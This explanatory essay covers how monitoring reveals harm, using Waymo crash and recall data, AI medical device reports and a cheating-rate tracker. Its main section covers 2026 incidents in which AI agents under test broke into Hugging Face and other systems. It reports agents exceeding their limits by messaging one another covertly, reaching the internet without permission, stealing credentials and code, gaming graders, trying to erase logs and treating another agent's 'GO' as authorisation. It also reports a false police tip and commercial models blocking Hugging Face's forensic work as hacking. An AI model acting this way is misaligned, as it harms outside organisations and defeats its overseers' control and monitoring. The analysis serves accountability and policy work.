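Monitoring a system in real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The best evidence on how well monitoring works comes from driverless cars.

### What makes monitoring informative

A count of accidents says little by itself. If a fleet has 100 crashes one year and 150 the next, it may look more dangerous, but if it drove 10 million miles in the first year and 30 million in the second, its crash rate halved. The rate is

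rate = number of harmful events / exposure

where exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could have happened, such as miles driven or patients treated. To judge whether a rate is high, an evaluator also needs a comparison group, such as human drivers on the same streets. And monitoring prevents further harm only if somebody with the power to fix or stop the system acts on it.

Rare harms require an enormous amount of exposure. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as people. American crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take

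(3 / 1.09) × 100 million miles ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for cars that sometimes fail:

| What the cars have to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
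| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their failure rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Showing that driverless cars cause 5 percent fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had covered only about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them. They recommended pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

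### Waymo's crash record

Alphabet's Waymo has since driven enough miles to allow some of these comparisons. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires the company to report every crash in which somebody alleges an injury or an airbag goes off, as well as many minor ones. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

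Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers. Its published rates and differences imply roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56.

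Waymo also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows an 82 percent reduction, so the adjustment can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

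The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because the police data don't count such vehicles either. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison.

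Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo publishes its mileage, the crashes it counted and their identifiers in NHTSA's public data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals. The insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for human-driven cars, and 90 percent fewer than for the newest of those cars. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, so it is stronger evidence that the result holds in other data than that an independent team would reach it. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

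The data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but they don't show that the reporting rule made the cars safer. Waymo had its own reasons to avoid crashes, so testing the rule's effect would require a comparison with driverless cars whose makers didn't have to report.

### Faults that didn't cause crashes

A crash rate also can't reveal dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Waymo has issued at least five recalls since December 2025, most of them for faults of this kind. Because the company owns the cars, a recall usually means that it updates their software:

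| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Finished 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Driving onto flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary measure first |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Finished 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet |
| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to police directing traffic | 4,488 | Finished 6 November 2026 |

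According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school bus fault began with a software release in August 2025. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company began releasing a fix on 5 November, about six weeks after the first case.

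NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of a media report about the 22 September incident. Good Morning America reported that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded more violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district told NHTSA about 19 of them and complained that five came after Waymo had written to reassure it about software updates.

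Those five cases don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo sent its letter on the day the updates began and some cars didn't receive them until 17 November. But the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026, when every car should have had the new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the updates. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March.

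Waymo's recall report doesn't include the number of times its cars encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of violations. A rate of 19 in 200 encounters would be dangerously high, but 19 in 200,000 might be lower than the rate for human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the report doesn't include those figures either.

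The freeway recalls follow a similar pattern. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On 18 May seven cars drove between the cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated the software on every car and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

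On 5 November three more cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a blockade. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying its driverless operations there "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it may return. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways elsewhere too. Nobody had been hurt in these incidents, and no car had hit anything.

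In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) attributes Waymo's latest freeway recall to 11 cases in which its robotaxis entered closed lanes. Waymo is still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Monitoring clearly led Waymo to rewrite software across its whole fleet within weeks and to take its cars off freeways before anyone got hurt. It was much less reliable at showing whether the repairs had worked. Waymo had installed the school bus fix before it announced the recall, so the legal process did little to speed up the repair. But the process gave NHTSA a public record of what the company said it had fixed, and a way to reopen the matter when the violations continued. Bus cameras and highway patrol officers also helped, because they could observe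 the cars without relying on Waymo.

### AI in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires manufacturers to report harm, but a bad diagnosis is harder to notice than a crash. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the agency had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6 percent, were recalled a total of 182 times. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

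These figures suggest that problems often surface soon after a product goes on sale, but they don't measure the risk to patients. A device that doctors use on a million people counts the same as one they never use. Popular devices may also have more recalls simply because more people can notice their faults.

The FDA's database of adverse events provides even less information about AI. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 of the problems might be related to the AI, and 148 reports didn't contain enough information to tell. The AI could therefore have contributed to anywhere from none to 256 (about 60 percent) of the 429 events.

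Babic and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the FDA's reporting system suits devices that break, but fits poorly with software that gradually becomes less accurate because its patients differ from the people in its training data. No single event marks that decline. Suppose a program that reads scans used to miss 5 percent of cancers and now misses 8 percent. If 50 in every 10,000 people scanned have cancer, missed cases rise from 2.5 to 4 per 10,000. A doctor who learns months later that one patient had a tumour can't tell whether it was an expected miss or a sign that the program is getting worse. A hospital could find out by following up a sample of patients each year to calculate the miss rate, which an incident form doesn't show.

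A pilot in Utah makes some of this checking part of a product's launch. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

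This design limits exposure while the evidence is weakest, and every decision in the first two stages gets a check, so the pilot will produce a rate and not just a count. But 100 patients without a mistake would only show that the error rate is probably below 3 percent, and 500 would lower the limit to 0.6 percent. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of getting through the first 500 without seeing one would be

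0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61 percent. Utah deals with rare dangers mostly by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The same schedule would be much too short for a drug that can kill.

The result will also depend on the reviewers, because a physician who agrees with the AI too readily will leave errors out of the record. Even a careful review of prescriptions doesn't show what happened to the patients. The state would learn more if physicians also reviewed a sample of prescriptions written by other doctors, without knowing which ones came from the AI. That would provide the comparison group the pilot otherwise lacks.

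### General-purpose models

Most public information about harm from general-purpose models comes from incident databases, reports by developers and repeated tests. The AI Incident Database collects cases largely from the press and covers every kind of AI. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*.

It is tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous, but people also used it far more. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT alone went from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If incidents had grown by 56 percent while all use of AI tripled, the rate would have fallen by almost half:

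1.56 / 3 = 0.52

That calculation is no more reliable as a measure of risk, because the number of ChatGPT users is a poor measure of exposure to deepfakes or faulty hiring software, and journalists' interest in AI failures may have changed. The database is useful for learning what can go wrong, but its totals can't show whether the risk is rising.

Developers see much more of what their users do. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic described one criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Reports like these show that monitoring leads companies to close accounts, and other companies can learn about new methods from them. But they include only misuse that a developer caught and chose to publish. If misuse falls by a quarter while a company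 doubles the share it catches, from 10 to 20 percent, the number of cases it catches still rises by half.

Repeated public tests avoid the problem of exposure because the tester knows how many times each model ran. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
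|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are real rates, and the models can be compared with one another. The differences are large enough to help a customer choose. A developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's two models have very different rates. If Gray Swan keeps the scenarios the same, the tracker could show whether new models cheat less than old ones, although developers could also train their models to do well on those scenarios.

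The tracker still measures behaviour in tests, so it is subject to the evaluation gap. Even an accurate rate wouldn't measure the total harm. Suppose a model cheats on 8 percent of a million tasks, and its successor cheats on 4 percent of 10 million. The rate has halved, but the number of tasks with cheating has risen from 80,000 to 400,000. A customer needs the rate to decide whether to trust the new model, but a regulator worried about the overall damage needs to know how many tasks were affected.

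### What general-purpose AI lacks

| Condition | Driverless cars | AI medical devices | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of harm | Companies must report crashes | Manufacturers must report serious harm, but many errors go unnoticed | Press reports, developers' own accounts and a few legal duties to report grave events |
| Exposure | Miles driven in each city | Number of devices, but rarely the number of patients | Known to developers, seldom public |
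| Comparison group | Human drivers on the same streets | Doctors working without the device, if somebody studies them | Other models in tests, but rarely anything in real use |
| Authority that can act | NHTSA and state regulators | FDA | The EU's AI Office, with narrower powers in California |

General-purpose AI does worst on the first three conditions. Counting failures is the hardest problem to fix, because a chatbot's bad advice leaves no physical evidence like a dented car, and a person who follows it may never learn that it was wrong. Comparison is also difficult, because the same model may write an essay for one user and run a company's software for another, and no single failure rate could cover both uses.

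Exposure should be much easier to measure. A developer knows how many requests its models handle and how many tasks its agents attempt, so it could publish those totals by type of use, as Waymo publishes its miles by city. It could also have reviewers check a random sample of agent tasks and report how many involved a serious violation. This could find violations that no user or journalist had reported. If the number of tasks with an unauthorised action fell from 50 to 25 between two yearly samples of 100,000 tasks, that would be good evidence of improvement, provided the reviewers were equally thorough and people used the agents for similar work. For catastrophes, developers would have to count near misses instead, like Waymo's drives through construction zones.

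## The 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed break-ins by their own models. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was a near miss, which can reveal weak protections before a worse event.

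### From the first signs to the full report

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another in May, two months before the break-in, although they were supposed to work separately. The first message, on 12 May, asked for a missing file. On 26 May some agents got onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know about the messages or understand their significance.

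On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a test of hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and found that the agents had gained administrator-level access to the service. It rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

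The agents were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack, shut the agents out and reported the matter to law enforcement. It told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but didn't know then whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its own data.

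OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in after another alert on 19 July, when the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

Fortune (2026) reported that in late July Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the incident, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its blog post. OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August. In a summary released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

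METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside review the same day. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents discovered the message board and 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the review to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. The review therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May.

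### Human review and monitoring

Nobody approved the agents' actions one by one, and there were too many for anyone to do so. An OpenAI representative told California legislators that the company and its advisers later had to go through billions of agent actions, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A full-time reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each action would need about 2,800 years to review one billion of them.

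People noticed suspicious patterns twice, in May and on 27 June. The May observation didn't reach the right people. The June responders knew that the agents were misusing OpenAI's systems but still thought the test could continue. They underestimated the danger of what they had found. This wasn't automation bias, because no machine advised them to carry on.

Some agents looked to each other for approval. One hesitated because attacking an outside company seemed to go beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A rule that agents must get permission for risky actions won't work if they accept that permission from other agents.

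Hugging Face's monitoring worked better than OpenAI's. It found the intrusion by using a language model to sort through security alerts. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. This slowed the investigation, and Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

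OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert on 27 June didn't stop the test. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

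### Capability testing as a source of risk

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also given them tasks that may have been impossible, since none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

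(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already cheated to get an answer that OpenAI's grading software would accept. But they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the software would also check how they had solved the task.

The test conditions seem to have made a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used with its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

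The hacking test was only one of the causes. In May, agents had tried to get around their restrictions during ordinary training, including while filling in a spreadsheet. A developer that stopped testing for hacking ability could still have agents that break rules when they get stuck, and it would know less about how much damage they could do.

### SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident

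The text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Event | Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | No |
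| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The deception category doesn't apply to behaviour in a test designed to produce that deception.

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The 24-hour warning about imminent danger goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the Hugging Face intrusion had qualified, and the 15 days had started when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

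Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He didn't explain which part of the definition it failed to meet. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed the deception category in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, not to produce an attack on a real company. It was unclear from the public facts whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the intrusion fell far short of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition,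 so the same doubts apply there.

Other accounts have made the law look narrower than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests meant to elicit the deception. The California State Assembly's briefing for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits the one category that might have applied.

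OpenAI's full report came out 16 days after Snow's testimony and strengthened the argument that the agents had been deceptive. Some agents had tried to erase or alter records of their work so that the grading software wouldn't detect their cheating. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs its graders and monitors use, and little sign that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers. A lawyer could therefore argue that the agents were cheating on a test, not subverting the company's controls.

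The argument about catastrophic risk also has reasonable points on both sides. SB 53's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Both happened here on a small scale, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The state's conclusion is defensible, but officials reached it before they had the best evidence against it.

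It is unclear whether the state has received anything under SB 53. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. The portal also takes developers' summaries of risk from internal use. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, then returned to discussing the threshold.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

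After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. Kyla Guru, a policy manager there, told the legislators that a review of 141,000 test logs had found three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models didn't have to break out of the test, which an outside partner ran, because they had internet access by mistake, although they had been told they had none. The organisations they entered had names very similar to those of the organisations in the test.

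Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) covers four cases in which models broke into outside systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

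That finding matters under SB 53 because an incident that injures nobody and does little damage is reportable only if it involves deception. Oddly, such an incident isn't reportable if the model breaks into a company openly. Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, which would put its actions outside the reporting duty however serious they were.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (September 2026). OpenAI has disclosed further incidents at outside testing companies, including one in which a faulty set-up at the security company Irregular let OpenAI's models onto the internet.

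Anthropic (October 2026) described a wider range of problems in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Guru had told legislators in August that the company was running only evaluations without open internet access for now. She may have meant only cybersecurity tests, since some evaluations still had internet access until the suspension in October.

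In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune (October 2026) reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." that the tip had been marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

### How to redraw the definition

Arnold and Llerena argue that SB 53 puts reporting and investigation in the wrong order. To know whether it must report an event, a developer has to decide whether the event involved deception and raised catastrophic risk, which may take an investigation. They would instead require reports of events the government is likely to learn from, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in a dangerous field, or a security failure. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if it caused no harm. Developers could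 send a short notice first and the details later, and an agency could adjust the list of reportable events as it learned more.

A simpler trigger would be a model entering an outside computer system without permission. Unauthorised entry is usually easier to establish than deception, and this trigger would cover the break-ins at all four companies. It might also have produced an early warning. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to post material on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had recognised this at the time, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the main attack.

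The number of reports would probably be manageable. At Anthropic's rate of three cases in 141,000 logs, a developer would file about 21 reports for every million test runs. But this trigger would miss the false police tip, because anyone can submit a form on a public website. A broader duty to report any unauthorised action that affects an outsider would cover the tip. It would also cover many trivial cases, which developers could report together every few months.

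Any new definition would also have to cover events that happen during tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. The bill's reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not apply to that break-in.

### How long detection and disclosure took

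| Event | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents get onto the internet, 26 May | Around the same time | Full account on 26 August, after 92 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | 21 July, after 10 days |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | During a review after 21 July | 30 July |
| Claude sends a false police tip, July | Within about two months | 9 October |

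OpenAI was quickest to disclose the incident in which the victim had already noticed the attack and gone public. When no outsider complained, an incident was discovered only if the developer searched its own records. The police, for example, had no reason to complain about a tip that looked like ordinary spam.

SB 53's 15-day deadline wouldn't have shortened most of these delays, even if the law defined incidents more broadly, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A company could take two months to notice a problem, report it two weeks later and still meet the deadline. If it never checked its logs, it might never discover an incident that it would have to report.

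Developers did not reveal all of the incidents themselves. Mission Local says that Reuters linked OpenAI to a case in May in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the case in the three months or more since it happened.

### Changes at the companies and in California

OpenAI shut down the tests involving the model family responsible by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model two days later. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

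These changes take substantial resources and address specific failures in the timeline. Their effect on risk is unknown. A year without another break-in would be encouraging, but outsiders would need to know how much testing OpenAI had done and how hard it had looked for problems.

Snow said that his office had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing procedures for future incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. If the investigation covers what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, it could answer the questions that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to address.

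OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53. The Next Web notes that the company once fought the law. Its leaders also opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

A shutdown requirement probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in by itself, because staff considered stopping the test on 27 June and decided against it. An audit had a better chance, because an auditor who asked which tests OpenAI was monitoring might have found that the company wasn't running its best monitors on some of the most dangerous tests.

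### Failed instruments or successful disclosure?

All four instruments fell short before the break-in. People saw warning signs and let the work continue, the best monitors were off, the capability test helped create the danger, and SB 53 didn't clearly require anyone to tell the state. On this reading, the public was lucky that the agents were looking for test answers and not something more harmful.

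Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point out that it brought more incidents to light. OpenAI identified itself a day after making the connection, which led Anthropic to search its logs and find three more cases. Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own. Within four months the governor had proposed compulsory testing and emergency shutdown powers, and he would have had much less evidence to go on if the companies had kept the incidents secret.

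OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence that companies will volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly and told law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to stay anonymous. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because the company found the cases in its own records and told the affected organisations itself. The German website is evidence that companies won't volunteer bad news. Nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept quiet or never noticed.

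Voluntary disclosure therefore seems to have worked reasonably well after one incident became public, but poorly as an early warning. Both readings can be true, because disclosure can lead to better rules even when the existing ones have failed.

A handful of incidents can prove that leading developers sometimes lose control of their tests, and a detailed timeline can show which alert somebody dismissed, but neither can show how common such events are across the industry or whether a different law would have prevented them. Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a rate because it includes the number of logs searched. It found three cases in 141,000 logs, or one in 47,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. That range is probably too narrow, since the three cases shared the same faulty set-up and the review may have missed others. If OpenAI,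 Google and Meta also published how many logs they had searched and how many break-ins they had found, regulators could start to see whether the new safeguards were reducing the rate.

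## What audits, inspections and disclosure achieved in other regulated fields

Regulators have used audits, inspections and disclosure rules on factories, mines, restaurants and hospitals for decades. Some studies measure a rule's effect on pollution, injuries or deaths, and one regulator in India let economists run randomised trials. There is no evidence this direct for AI policy. The results from the older fields are mixed, and AI regulators may learn more from some of the failures than from the successes.

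### Changing who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and plants that filed no report could lose their water and electricity. But the plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

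Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant.
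- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors put 93 percent of plants within the legal limit for particles in the air. When independent teams measured the same plants, 59 percent were over it. Across all pollutants, the researchers' estimates imply these shares of readings within the limit:

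| | According to the auditor | According to independent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% |

The gap shrank by about 80 percent, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

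About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations harshly. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

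The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers have good reasons to think the extreme ones are genuine. They also can't tell which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The new system did not get more plants to file reports, and about three in ten still filed none. Some of those plants said the rule didn't apply to them, as many New York employers say about the city's hiring law.

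### Why more inspections did so little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial, which tested the same regulator's own inspections. The trial doubled the inspection rate for some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, although an earlier version of the paper reports that these plants became more than twice as likely to receive a citation.

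The problem seems to have been which plants the inspectors visited. When the regulator made the choice, it visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

This fits the inspection condition. Doubling the chance of a visit doubles the expected penalty, but if the penalty is only a warning letter, the expected penalty is still close to zero. The random visits mostly reached plants that the regulator would not have punished severely.

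Random checks worked better on the auditors because any auditor could lose money over an inaccurate reading. Random inspections can still help find offenders the regulator doesn't suspect. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor even though it targeted its visits aggressively, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Safety records in mine owners' financial reports

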